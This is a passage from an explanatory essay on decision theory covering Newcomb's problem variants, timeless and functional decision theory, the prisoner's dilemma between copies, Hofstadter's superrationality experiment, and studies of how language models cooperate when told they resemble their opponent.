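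If the forecast depends on the player's choice in this way and is right with probability p, her expected winnings are:

One box: 1,000,000p

Both boxes: 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing and two-boxing have equal expected payoffs when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, where p is the predictor's accuracy, so one-boxing is better whenever p exceeds 0.5005. If the predictor errs once in a thousand games, one-boxing yields an average of $999,000 and two-boxing $2,000. At 90% accuracy, the averages are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Yudkowsky can just about imagine a human interviewer reaching that accuracy after an hour's conversation.

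These formulas assume that the Predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of player. More generally, let Δ be how much choosing one box instead of both raises the probability that box B is full. One-boxing then yields an average of 1,000,000Δ − 1,000 dollars more than two-boxing. With equal accuracy, Δ is 2p − 1. A Predictor who fills box B for everybody is right about every one-boxer, but Δ is zero, so a player should take both boxes.

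*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a small computer version of the problem. The player is a learning program that guards against the worst case among the hypotheses it has not ruled out. The transparent box holds $1, and one-boxing is best when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, which matches the formula if the large prize is ten times the small one. A predictor with accuracy 0.5 guesses at random, so its forecast is independent of the program's policy. When the program knows all the rewards, it chooses the better option.

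A fallible forecast is harder to represent in a TDT graph, because Andy's computation and the Predictor's can have different outputs and so cannot share a node. If they had separate, unconnected nodes, the graph would make them independent, and nobody could infer anything about box B from watching Andy choose. Yudkowsky therefore draws an arrow from the output of Andy's computation to the forecast, which he treats as an ordinary physical event that matches the output with a probability of 0.999.

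An observer can use this arrow to infer the forecast from Andy's choice or the reverse, but Andy's decision depends on which way the arrow points. If it ran from the forecast to his computation, he would cut it whenever he supposed a different output. The contents of box B would then stay the same, and he would take both boxes like any causal agent.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons for his choice of direction:

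- If somebody altered Andy's computation, for example by changing a parameter in it, the Predictor would alter its simulation. If somebody altered the simulation, Andy would not change to match.
- Whether a particular forecast is mistaken is a fact about the world that somebody could discover, since it depends on which approximation the Predictor happened to run.
- The Predictor's computation would need a logical node of its own only if it ran in more than one place that mattered to the problem.

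Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and attributes this to the graphs, which were made for chains of causes in which each link screens off the earlier ones. In a proof, by contrast, if A implies B and B implies C, somebody who knows A can be certain of C without further information about B. Two related mathematical facts also have no natural order, so the mathematics doesn't determine which way the arrow between them should point. Yudkowsky says that if the arrow ever leads an agent to imagine a world it can tell is inconsistent, he will have to discard the arrow and look for something better.

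The argument about altering Andy is the best of the three, because anyone could check it by experiment. But it concerns changes that somebody makes to Andy before the forecast, and at eight o'clock he is not making any such change. Yudkowsky's other defence is that advice should not change abruptly when a probability moves from zero to something tiny. It would be strange for Andy to take one box if the Predictor never errs and both if it errs once in 10¹⁰⁰ games. This gives Yudkowsky a reason to want an arrow in that direction, but it doesn't explain what the arrow represents.

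### Predicting from nationality

William MacAskill describes a much cruder method in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The Predictor looks only at a player's nationality, filling box B for every Scot and leaving it empty for every English player.

Suppose that half the players are Scottish, that 90% of the Scots take one box, and that 90% of the English take both. The Predictor is then right 90% of the time. Somebody who studied the records could not tell it from a simulator with the same accuracy, but a player who knew the method would reason quite differently:

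| | Simulator, 90% accurate | Nationality predictor, 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings of past one-boxers | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Average winnings of past two-boxers | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| What a Scot can expect from one box | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| What a Scot can expect from both | $101,000 | $1,001,000 |
| What an English player can expect from one box | $900,000 | $0 |
| What an English player can expect from both | $101,000 | $1,000 |

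No arrow runs from a player's computation to her nationality, so Δ is zero and taking both boxes gains $1,000. This remains true even if the method is 99.9% accurate. Better accuracy would mean nationality is a better guide to what people choose, but her choice still couldn't change her nationality.

An evidential agent who knows her nationality also takes both boxes, because nationality screens off her act from the contents of box B. The two theories differ if she has forgotten whether she is Scottish. An evidential agent would then take only box B, because doing so is good news about her nationality. A TDT agent would put the chance that box B is full at 50% whatever she did, and would expect $500,000 from taking box B alone and $501,000 from taking both.

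The predictors also differ in whether deciding early would help. Yudkowsky points out that if a player could irrevocably resolve to take one box before the Predictor examined her, every decision theory would recommend it. A Predictor that simulated her would detect the resolution and fill the box, but the resolution would not help an English player whose Predictor predicts from passports.

MacAskill thinks it counts against FDT that it would probably recommend taking both boxes here. A predictor could also use a player's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box in her favourite colour and rely on her finding it hard to leave behind. It only has to do slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. In most such problems the predictor runs nothing like the player's algorithm, so FDT would recommend two-boxing, as causal decision theory does, even though the appeal of one-boxing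 was supposed to be a main reason for accepting FDT. MacAskill argues that people who felt that appeal were not thinking about whether anybody had simulated them. Neal similarly suggests that FDT may recommend two-boxing against a predictor that sorts people into categories.

MacAskill reports Abram Demski's suggestion that a defender of the theory could accept two-boxing in these cases. That seems to me consistent with the theory's commitments, and it is less of a drawback than MacAskill thinks.

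In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the Predictor has correctly predicted the choices of a thousand strangers, and most readers assume it does this by reading each player's mind. They are much less tempted to leave the $1,000 behind when they learn that it only checks passports.

Many realistic predictors would combine both kinds of information. In Sjölander's graph of Newcomb's problem, background traits such as age, sex and education influence both the player's decision theory and the forecast. The graph also has an arrow from her decision theory to the forecast, which belongs there if the Predictor also measures things her theory could affect, such as eye movements, body language or brain activity. If she had a different theory, those signs would differ and so would the forecast, whereas a forecast based only on her age, sex and education would stay the same.

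MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a predictor and a statistical regularity. Suppose some physical condition S makes people likely to take one box and also causes box B to contain money. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that another agent looks at S and puts the money in. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to switch to one-boxing, and asks why it should matter that the influence passes through an agent. On Yudkowsky's graph it need not matter, because if the agent looks only at S, and S comes before the player's reasoning, the player's choice has no effect on the box in either version.

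MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. Someone makes S more complicated step by step until it fully simulates the player. At some step FDT must switch from two boxes to one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Every theory that compares expected values has a tipping point, as EDT does at 0.5005, and near that point the two options are worth almost the same. If Δ rises gradually as S comes to track more of the player's reasoning, FDT's switch is equally harmless. But if a process either runs her computation or doesn't, Δ could jump from zero to nearly one, and then the objection stands.

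### Not knowing which predictor it is

A player who has seen only the Predictor's track record cannot tell whether it simulates people or sorts them by nationality. Yudkowsky handles a similar difficulty in another puzzle, where a man does not know which of two computations he runs, by adding a gating variable that determines which computation the man's act depends on. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from this variable to the act but not to either computation, because the variable cannot change what a computation outputs.

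Here the gate would settle how the Predictor works. Let q be the probability that the forecast depends on the player's computation and is right with probability p. Otherwise the forecast ignores her computation, and box B is full with some probability r. Her expected winnings are:

One box: 1,000,000 × [qp + (1 − q)r]

Both boxes: 1,000,000 × [q(1 − p) + (1 − q)r] + 1,000

The terms with r cancel when she compares the two, so she should take one box if

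q(2p − 1) > 0.001

If the simulator would err once in a thousand games, q has to be only slightly more than 0.1% for her to do better by taking one box. With these prizes, she should take both boxes only if she is about 99.9% sure that the Predictor ignores her reasoning. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, q would have to be a little over 10%. She doesn't treat her choice as evidence about which Predictor she faces in either calculation, because no arrow runs from her computation to the gate.

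Uncertainty about when the Predictor acts causes a TDT agent less trouble. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky also describes, the Predictor may have already filled or emptied box B based on a forecast, or may wait to do so until it has seen the player choose. A second predictor, which has never been wrong, tells the player that either she will take both boxes and the Predictor will act afterwards, or she will take only box B and the Predictor has already acted.

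A causal agent who expects to take both boxes infers that the Predictor will be watching, which makes it better to take one. But if she then expects to take one, she infers that the Predictor has already acted, which makes it better to take both. A TDT agent can settle on taking one box, provided that any forecast depends on her computation, because box B then depends on her output whether the Predictor has already acted or will be watching.

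### Drescher's digit of pi

The arrows so far have come from knowing how the Predictor works, but TDT also needs a general test for which other computations depend on the agent's own. Yudkowsky gave Gary Drescher one by email. Under this test, a computation D depends on C if, given what we don't yet know, supposing various outputs for C lets us infer something new about D's output. Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, published on 4 February 2010, gives an example in which this test goes wrong.

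Both boxes are transparent. The Predictor infallibly simulates what the player would do if she saw the million. It also picks an enormous number i at random and computes whether the i-th digit of pi is zero. It tells her i, but she cannot calculate the digit and gives it a 10% chance of being zero. The Predictor puts in the million if either she would take one box or the digit is zero, but not both.

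| On seeing the million, she would take | The digit is | The million is there |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Not zero | Yes |
| One box | Zero | No |
| Both boxes | Not zero | No |
| Both boxes | Zero | Yes |

Once the player sees the million, she can infer that the digit is not zero if she takes one box and zero if she takes both. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on her decision, so a TDT agent must suppose a different digit whenever she supposes a different choice. If she cares enough about the digit being zero, she will take both boxes to make it zero.

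But she has no choice about a digit of pi. Over many games with different players and different digits, about 10% of the digits will be zero for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, but one-boxers will find the million in 90% of games and two-boxers in 10%. Under the definition, evidence counts as control, which is the mistake TDT was meant to avoid.

Yudkowsky replied that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two repairs. One was to work out which mathematical facts make others true and draw a graph of them. Drescher asked what the arrows in such a graph would mean and why they would never form a loop. He added that anyone with a method for answering such questions could apply it directly to whether one-boxing leads to the million, and would not need the rest of TDT.

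Yudkowsky preferred the other repair, which separates what the player knows by mathematical reasoning from what she has learned by looking. She knows how her choice and the digit are related only because she can see into the box, so the box should be a physical node, with one arrow from the simulation of her choice and another from the digit. When she supposes a different choice, the contents of the box change but the digit does not.

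Drescher doubted that physical and mathematical knowledge could be kept apart. Someone who reads a theorem off the screen of a theorem-proving program has looked at a physical object, but has surely also learned some mathematics. The Predictor might also calculate from the laws of physics that the million will be in the box, and tell the player this as a mathematical result before she opens her eyes.

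Yudkowsky then proposed that a decision controls something else only if the correlation between them arises without anybody having already computed the decision. Suppose a perfect predictor tells an agent that it will make the same choice as Agent X in a game where each must cooperate or defect, and Agent X turns out to be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The predictor found the match by working out the agent's choice and comparing it with the paper. The agent doesn't control the paper, which would still say "Defect" if the agent cooperated. But if somebody compares two programs and can see that their outputs must match before knowing either output, each program controls the other's output.

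Some readers of the paper disagreed, arguing that if the predictor is always right, the two choices cannot differ, so the agent is choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and should cooperate. An evidential agent reasons this way, and the same reasoning would imply that the player can choose the digit of pi.

The condition explains why Andy controls his simulation. He knows that they match because they run the same program, and he could know this before either of them had chosen. But the condition is not a definition. Drescher noted that Yudkowsky was using arrows to explain dependence, but an agent must know what depends on what before it can draw the arrows. By the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky wanted to separate mathematical uncertainty, where inferences run both ways, from physical uncertainty, where influence runs only forwards. This needed a special rule that anything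 an agent learns from the effects of its own decision stays on the physical side. He wrote that he could hope the rule followed from something more elegant, "but it would only be hope".

### Are one-boxers rewarded for being irrational?

Someone could accept every arrow in Andy's graph and still think that he should take both boxes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why it did not persuade him. He shares the standard view that it is sometimes better to be irrational. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor is very good but not perfect. Whatever a player sees in the boxes, she gets $1,000 more by taking both, although most people who take one box leave rich.

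The usual reply is that anybody can take one box. A commenter on Schwarz's post also argues that if the predictor never errs, no causal agent will see the million, so it is pointless to ask how well she would do if she saw it. If the predictor rarely errs, the commenter adds, causal agents will rarely see it. Schwarz answers that he meant the predictor to be fallible, and agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He prefers to test a theory by its results over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, but admits he cannot prove this test is better.

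Yudkowsky and Soares tried to settle the matter by comparing winnings only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. Schwarz points out that a causal theorist will not count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the theorist thinks the agent cannot control. The two sides disagree about whether he can, so comparing winnings does not settle the dispute. The comparison does show that a causal agent has reason to regret his theory. At six in the morning he would gladly bind himself to take one box, but at eight he would wish he were free to take both, although he has learned nothing unexpected in between.

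Schwarz also questions the charge that causal theorists imagine impossible worlds. He says that when they ask what would happen if a player took one box, they can suppose that her decision function outputs "one box" too. This avoids the impossibility when the predictor uses nationality, and probably when the predictor makes occasional mistakes. It does not help Bob, because the simulation runs the same function as he does, and he still has to imagine that the function gave a different answer in the simulation.

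A LessWrong user replying to Schwarz suggests that a person facing a predictor may be only the predictor's model of her. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself. Andy could not be so sure, because his simulation hears the same recording and would feel just as certain. If he gives himself a 50% chance of being the simulation, and cares what the real Andy wins, he has a purely causal reason to take one box. Doing so would put $1,000,000 in box B if he is the simulation and lose him $1,000 if he is the real Andy, for an expected gain of $499,500. A player whose Predictor has only looked at her passport cannot reason this way, because there is no simulation she could be.

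## The prisoner's dilemma: exact copies and people who are only partly alike

If Andy cannot tell whether he is the simulation, he has a causal reason to take one box, but only because both versions of him care what the real Andy wins. The prisoner's dilemma removes that shared interest. Two players, who each want money only for themselves, choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can communicate with the other. The payoffs are:

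| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $3 each | $0 for her, $5 for the other |
| She defects | $5 for her, $0 for the other | $1 each |

A player who defects gets $5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, but two players who both reason this way get $1 each when they could have had $3 each.

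The other player's choice takes the place of box B. A causal agent who thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p expects 3p dollars from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p dollars from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + p dollars for every value of p, so she defects whoever the other player is. A TDT agent cannot decide until she knows whether the other player's choice depends on her own computation.

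### Software twins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a version of the dilemma that he finds the most convincing case against CDT. A deterministic AI program wants money for itself and doesn't care about copies of itself. Somebody makes a perfect copy and gives both programs identical inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard and markers. Each program can either send $1,000,000 to its twin or take $1,000 for itself. They choose at the same time, and they are so far apart that not even light could travel between them before they choose.

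A causal program that assigns a 1% probability to its twin cooperating calculates an expected payoff of $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting, so it defects. Its twin does the same calculation, and each receives $1,000. In a TDT program's graph, one logical node has arrows to both choices, so the program compares $1,000,000 if both cooperate with $1,000 if both defect, and it cooperates. With the payoffs in the table, it would compare $3 with $1.

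Carlsmith uses a whiteboard example to show how closely the twins' choices are linked. Whatever one twin writes on its whiteboard also appears on the other's. If someone offered the program ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail, whatever it tried. When the program thinks "even if my twin cooperates, I would do better by defecting", it is considering an outcome that can't occur.

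Yudkowsky objected to Bob's reasoning in the same way, but the causal theorist's position is harder to defend with the twins because there is no Predictor who pays people for being irrational. Uncertainty about which twin it is doesn't help the program either, because each twin's only goal is money for itself, and each would be $1,000 richer by taking the $1,000.

The twins don't decide between TDT and EDT, since an evidential program also cooperates. Carlsmith himself rejects CDT without settling on a replacement.

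He also doubts that the copy has to be perfect. The twins might wear different coloured hats, or the copying might introduce small errors. Like the colour of Andy's room, such differences don't matter if they never affect the choice. A difference in what the twins know about the game is more likely to matter. Suppose one twin sees a light come on once the other has chosen. It might then think that it can no longer affect the other's choice and may as well defect, which would never occur to the twin without the light.

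### The part of a mind that decides

Nate Soares, replying to Carlsmith, argued that to cooperate, two players need to share only the part of their minds that makes this decision.

His example is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but either can catch a hare alone. If Soares and Carlsmith faced each other in a stag hunt, both would recognise the game, do the same short calculation, reason a little about the other, and go for the stag. If each instead had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, they would almost certainly miss the bonus, because what people draw depends on many personal details that these two don't share.

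Soares therefore prefers to say that neither hunter controls the other and that the calculation they share determines what both of them do. Carlsmith found this description coherent but suspected that the difference was mostly one of wording, and the advice to the hunters is the same either way.

How much two people must have in common for their choices to match depends on how they decide. Soares says he has settled on a decision theory, so a short calculation determines his choice in a simple game. Someone still wavering between theories is also influenced by temperament and arguments they have recently heard, so almost everything about them affects the decision. Two strangers who use the same simple method can therefore match more reliably than two sisters who are both undecided.

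### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested whether intelligent people would see themselves as sharing a line of reasoning. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport had already made a version of the argument that they should in 1966, though he later favoured a different solution to the dilemma. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints Hofstadter's *Scientific American* column about the test.

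He wrote to twenty friends around the United States, including a married couple and two people he saw every day. Each was to answer "C" or "D", and Hofstadter would use that one letter as their move against each of the other nineteen, with the payoffs in the table above. The magazine would pay the winnings. The letter told them:

- to try to get as much money as possible for themselves, and not to care about beating the others
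- not to expect any chance to share the money afterwards
- to consult nobody, and to telephone with an answer and a short reason on the day the letter arrived
- that they were all very bright, and about equally so

A postscript asked them to imagine that all the others had answered a week earlier, and to consider whether this would change their choice.

Six people cooperated and fourteen defected. Hofstadter's figures for the winnings are all correct, as the sums show:

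| | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 cooperate | 19 × $3 = $57 | |
| All 20 defect | | 19 × $1 = $19 |
| 19 cooperate, 1 defects | 18 × $3 = $54 | 19 × $5 = $95 |
| 11 cooperate, 9 defect (an example in the letter) | 10 × $3 = $30 | 11 × $5 + 8 × $1 = $63 |
| 6 cooperate, 14 defect (the result) | 5 × $3 = $15 | 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43 |

The players averaged $34.60. Even the defectors got $14 less than everyone would have had if all twenty had cooperated.

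Hofstadter had hoped that all twenty players would cooperate. In his view, if reasoning dictates an answer to the dilemma, it dictates the same answer to everybody who reasons well, just as two students in different states will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Rational players will therefore all cooperate or all defect. Each gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect, so he concludes that they should cooperate. He calls players "superrational" if they take into account that the others are also reasoning this way and are relying on them to do the same.

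He anticipated the complaint that this is a belief in magic. Suppose somebody has worked out 507 ÷ 13 as 49 and is about to seal the answer in an envelope when she notices her mistake. She corrects it to 39 and now expects the other envelopes on the desk to contain 39 as well. She knows that only her opinion of those numbers has changed, not the numbers themselves. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's treatment of the two calculators, and it shows why a player could cooperate even if the others had already sent in their answers.

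Few of his friends saw it this way. David Policansky said that pressing D would get him more than pressing C, and that nothing else mattered. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate, but decided that his choice would not affect anyone else's and that he should treat theirs as fixed. A causal theorist would accept both arguments. Martin Gardner, who compared the problem to Newcomb's, defected with regret. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on why cooperation succeeds when the same players meet repeatedly, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

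Hofstadter wrote that those who cooperated mostly did so "for the wrong reasons". Chris Morgan flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 gained by cooperating than $10 gained by defecting. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to list him as a defector.

### Predicting other people and deciding for them

The first seven replies that Hofstadter describes were five D's and two C's. At that rate, twenty people would produce about fourteen D's and six C's, which is what happened. His friends were alike in that similar pressures acted on all of them and pushed a predictable share toward each choice. This kind of likeness lets somebody forecast how a group will divide, but it doesn't follow that if one member had decided differently, the others would have too.

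Scott Buresh came close to combining the two ideas. He assumed that everybody had the same thoughts as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and made the good forecast that about a third of the players would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. (If six of the others cooperated, he would get $43 by defecting and $18 by cooperating, a ratio closer to two and a half.) Hofstadter objects that Buresh used his own mind as a model of the others up to the last step, then treated his final decision as his alone, although players who had all the same thoughts would reach that step too.

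An evidential player might hope to do better by counting her own choice as a sample of one. Suppose she starts out considering every possible share of cooperators equally likely. By Laplace's rule for estimating a proportion from a sample, she should give each of the others a 2/3 chance of cooperating if she cooperates, and 1/3 if she defects. In each pairing she then expects $2.00 from cooperating and about $2.33 from defecting, so she defects. If she also knew of the seven replies, the two chances would be 40% and 30%, and she would learn very little from her own choice. A TDT player ignores this kind of evidence when deciding.

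The trial is weak evidence about how superrational people would behave, because Hofstadter never said in his letter that the players were superrational. He later wished he had included a paragraph saying that everybody was very rational and should decide by reasoning alone, including reasoning about the others' reasoning. He did say that they were all about equally bright, but the replies show that little follows from this. Many fourth-graders get long division wrong, even though each problem has one correct answer. Likewise, even if the dilemma has one correct answer, a player needs some reason to believe that these particular people will find it.

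Bob Wolf, a logician who also argued for defecting, devised a second game to show how fragile such trust can be. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses the button gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Wolf said he would press without a qualm. Holding back pays more on average only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10%. If they decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to hold back. Hofstadter was sure that he would hold back, but he saw how the slightest doubt could grow. A player who notices herself wavering, and believes that the others think as she does, has reason to think they are wavering too, which gives her more reason to press.

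### When the other player may or may not match

Most pairs of people are neither software twins nor complete strangers. Let q be the probability that the other player runs the same computation as she does, assuming that there is a fact about this. If the other player runs something else, let r be the probability that they cooperate anyway, whatever she does. Her expected winnings are:

Cooperate: 3q + 3r(1 − q)

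Defect: q + (1 − q)(1 + 4r)

The difference between them is 2q − (1 − q)(1 + r), so cooperating is better when

q > (1 + r) / (3 + r)

If the other player matches her choice, cooperating earns her $3 instead of $1, a gain of $2. If not, cooperating costs her $1 against a defector and $2 against a cooperator, or 1 + r dollars on average, where r is the chance that the other player cooperates.

| Chance that a non-matching player cooperates (r) | Cooperate if q is above |
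|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 39.4% |
| 0.5 | 42.9% |
| 1 | 50% |

She needs more similarity when strangers are kinder because she wants only money, and she gains more by defecting against a stranger who will cooperate regardless. If she also cared about the other player's winnings, she would have a reason to cooperate that has nothing to do with TDT.

The threshold depends heavily on the prizes. In Carlsmith's version, cooperating costs you $1,000 and a twin who does the same is worth $1,000,000 to you, so q only has to be above 0.1%, whatever r is. Multiplying every prize by the same number doesn't change the threshold.

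As with the player who doesn't know the Predictor's method, q describes a gating variable that her decision cannot influence. Soares points out that CDT, EDT and his own theory all handle such uncertainty by working out each case separately and weighting it by its probability. All three also imply that she should defect if the other player's choice is independent of hers, so their recommendations can differ only because of the case in which the match is perfect. A critic who accepts cooperation between exact twins cannot reject it for everyone else merely because real people are never exact twins.

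The same method applies to Hofstadter's game. Suppose k of the other nineteen players run her computation, and m of the rest cooperate for reasons of their own. She gets 3k + 3m by cooperating and 19 + 4m by defecting, so she should cooperate when

3k > 19 + m

If no one else cooperates, a player earns more by cooperating only when at least seven others reason as she does. Hofstadter's trial had only six cooperators. Even if all six had reasoned exactly as he hoped, they earned $15 each and would have earned $19 each by defecting together. A TDT agent who knew what the other players were like would have defected, because Hofstadter's argument shows what a group of matching reasoners should do and his friends were not such a group.

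### Estimating the chance of a match

How often two people agree is a poor measure of q. Suppose two players each defect in 90% of dilemmas. If they decide independently, they will both defect 81% of the time and both cooperate 1% of the time, so they will agree in 82% of games although q is zero. Only agreement beyond this level suggests a match. If a fraction q of their decisions come from the same computation, and the rest are independent with the same overall rates, they will agree with probability

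A = q + (1 − q) × 0.82

so q = (A − 0.82) / 0.18. Two players who agree in 91% of games would have a q of 50%.

Even this figure can be too high. Two people may agree because both have just read the same newspaper column on trust, or because both grew up in places where people defect less. A TDT agent takes her own starting point as given, so she shouldn't count agreement that comes only from such shared influences. Knowing the reasons behind the choices helps, which is why Hofstadter's request for a short explanation was so useful. If a new argument changes both players' minds at the same point, this is better evidence of a shared computation than a long record of matching answers.

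The evidence should also come from decisions like the one at hand. Carlsmith notes that when nothing is at stake, people experiment and choose for arbitrary reasons, so two players who differ only slightly could quickly start making different choices. The same players might choose very similarly when they can win real money, though a large prize could also make their choices differ more if it makes one of them nervous.

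Wishful thinking can distort the estimate of q because a high q would be good news. A player who hopes for $3 each will want to believe that the other player is just like her, and the thought "any sensible person would see this" can make q seem close to one. Suppose q is really 20% and r is 30%. Cooperating is then worth $1.32 on average and defecting $1.96. If she persuades herself that q is 50%, she will expect $1.95 from cooperating and $1.60 from defecting, so she will cooperate and get 64 cents less on average than if she had defected.

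She can guard against this by estimating q before working out which choice it favours, and by asking what she would have believed about the other player if the prizes had rewarded being different. A player who hopes for the $5 may be tempted the other way, and convince herself that she alone will see the advantage of defecting while everyone like her cooperates. Hofstadter compares this to wishing that a friend with exactly your taste in music would go to the concert you have decided to skip, and report back. The more her taste resembles yours, the more you would value her report, but the less likely she is to go.

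### Language models told how alike they are

AI language models are convenient subjects for this question because anyone can run the same model twice. Left to themselves, they mostly behave like Policansky. *CoopEval*, a 2026 comparison of ways to make cooperation advantageous, reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing partial similarity. The researchers put nine models, several chosen partly for their low cost, into a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model that the other player was X% similar to it in how it reasons and reaches conclusions about the same strategic problem, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The instructions added that both players had seen this similarity score and were independently trying to maximise their own points. The researchers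 sampled each decision ten times.

Six of the models always defected at 0%, became fully cooperative somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at the 80% level, where it did so 70% of the time, and went back to always defecting at higher levels. The older GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, though its cooperation rate rose slowly.

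Each player received 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 3 and the cooperator 0. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's score by 1 point whatever the other player does, and a match is worth 2 points, so the threshold is q = 1/2 for any r. If the six models took X as the value of q, they therefore changed their behaviour somewhat above the formula's threshold. Multiplying all the payoffs by three or by ten did not change the pattern. When the researchers raised only the benefit that a cooperator gives to the other player, three of the models began cooperating almost all the time at scores between 10% and 30%. The formula predicts both results.

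The models' written reasoning also partly fits this account. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, and calculated an expected value. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal theorist, treating the other player as a separate agent over whom it had no control. The reasoning rarely showed concern for the two players' total winnings, so the cooperation does not seem to come from kindness.

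But the models were much worse at judging whether a score was informative. In another version, the researchers told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which had nothing to do with either player. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally recognised that the score was noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%. Kundu and colleagues mention a similar weakness in humans, who have been more helpful to strangers after learning that they share a birthday.

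The models also overrated their similarity when they estimated it themselves. On a set of very hard exam questions, different models' answers rarely agreed, and when the researchers used the rate of agreement as the similarity score, the models nearly always defected. When each model read another's answers and explanations and rated how alike they were, the scores were far higher and cooperation became common. The models had not been told that their ratings would affect a later game, so they were not inflating them to get a better payoff. Another reasoner's explanation can apparently seem familiar even when it leads to different answers.

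Two players with a similarity score of 100% can still make different choices. An early version of the instructions said only "you are X% similar to your opponent". Some models took this as the chance that the two answers would be correlated, while others took it as the chance that both players were drawing from the same distribution of answers, which is a much weaker link. The models in this experiment, like most language models, answered with some randomness, so the same model could give different answers to the same question. If two copies of a model each cooperate 70% of the time with independent randomness, they will make the same choice only 58% of the time. To match every time, they would have to share their random numbers as well as their code.

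The behaviour of large language models gives some support to Soares's claim that only the deciding part has to match. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves. Being the same model mattered only as a sign that the other player would choose similarly.

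Simply telling a model that it faces itself has less consistent effects. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play twenty rounds of a game in which each received 10 points per round and could put some into a common pool, which grew by 60% and was split equally. A player gets back 0.8 points for each point it contributes, but if it faces a true copy that always matches its contribution, it gets back 1.6 and should contribute everything.

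Under instructions to put collective welfare first, all four models contributed less on average when they were told that they were playing themselves. Under instructions to maximise their own payoff, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed more when told this. Most of these differences shrank to less than a point after the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons. The design is also a poor test of TDT, because the models were really playing against different models, and because over twenty rounds a player has an ordinary incentive to cooperate now so that the other will cooperate later.

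### When copies need to choose differently

Matching choices are an advantage in the prisoner's dilemma because the best outcome two matching players can reach is mutual cooperation. Hofstadter checked whether they could do better by leaving the choice to chance. If each cooperates with probability p, each can expect 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which rises steadily to $3 when p is 1. Chance would help only if a lone defector got more than $6, because the larger prize would then be worth the risk of some mutual defection.

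In other games, reasoning alike is a disadvantage. Hofstadter imagines an oil trillionaire who offers twenty people a billion dollars, which goes to whoever sends a telegram, as long as nobody else sends one. If all twenty reason alike and make a definite choice, either all of them send a telegram or none do, so nobody wins. Their best common policy is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only on one particular number. The chance that exactly one person sends it is then about 38%, which gives each player a little under a 2% chance of the billion. Each player also has to stick to the policy after rolling any other number.

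Even this fails for exact software copies, since identical pseudo-random numbers would give every copy the same roll. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in language models playing against themselves. Some models used the knowledge that they shared an identity in games that reward matching, but in games where the players had to do different things, that knowledge gave them no way to break the tie and could push both towards the same choice. Copies can act differently only if something distinguishes them, such as a number assigned to each player. They could then all follow the rule "send the telegram if your number is 1", which is one algorithm but becomes twenty different computations once each player's number is filled in.

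## The chewing-gum problem: a population that runs two different procedures

In the telegram game, everybody follows one rule, and each player's assigned number determines which action the rule requires of her. In the chewing-gum problem, a gene determines which of two rules a person follows, and nobody predicts or copies anybody else. The question is whether a person can improve his prospects by choosing what healthy people choose.

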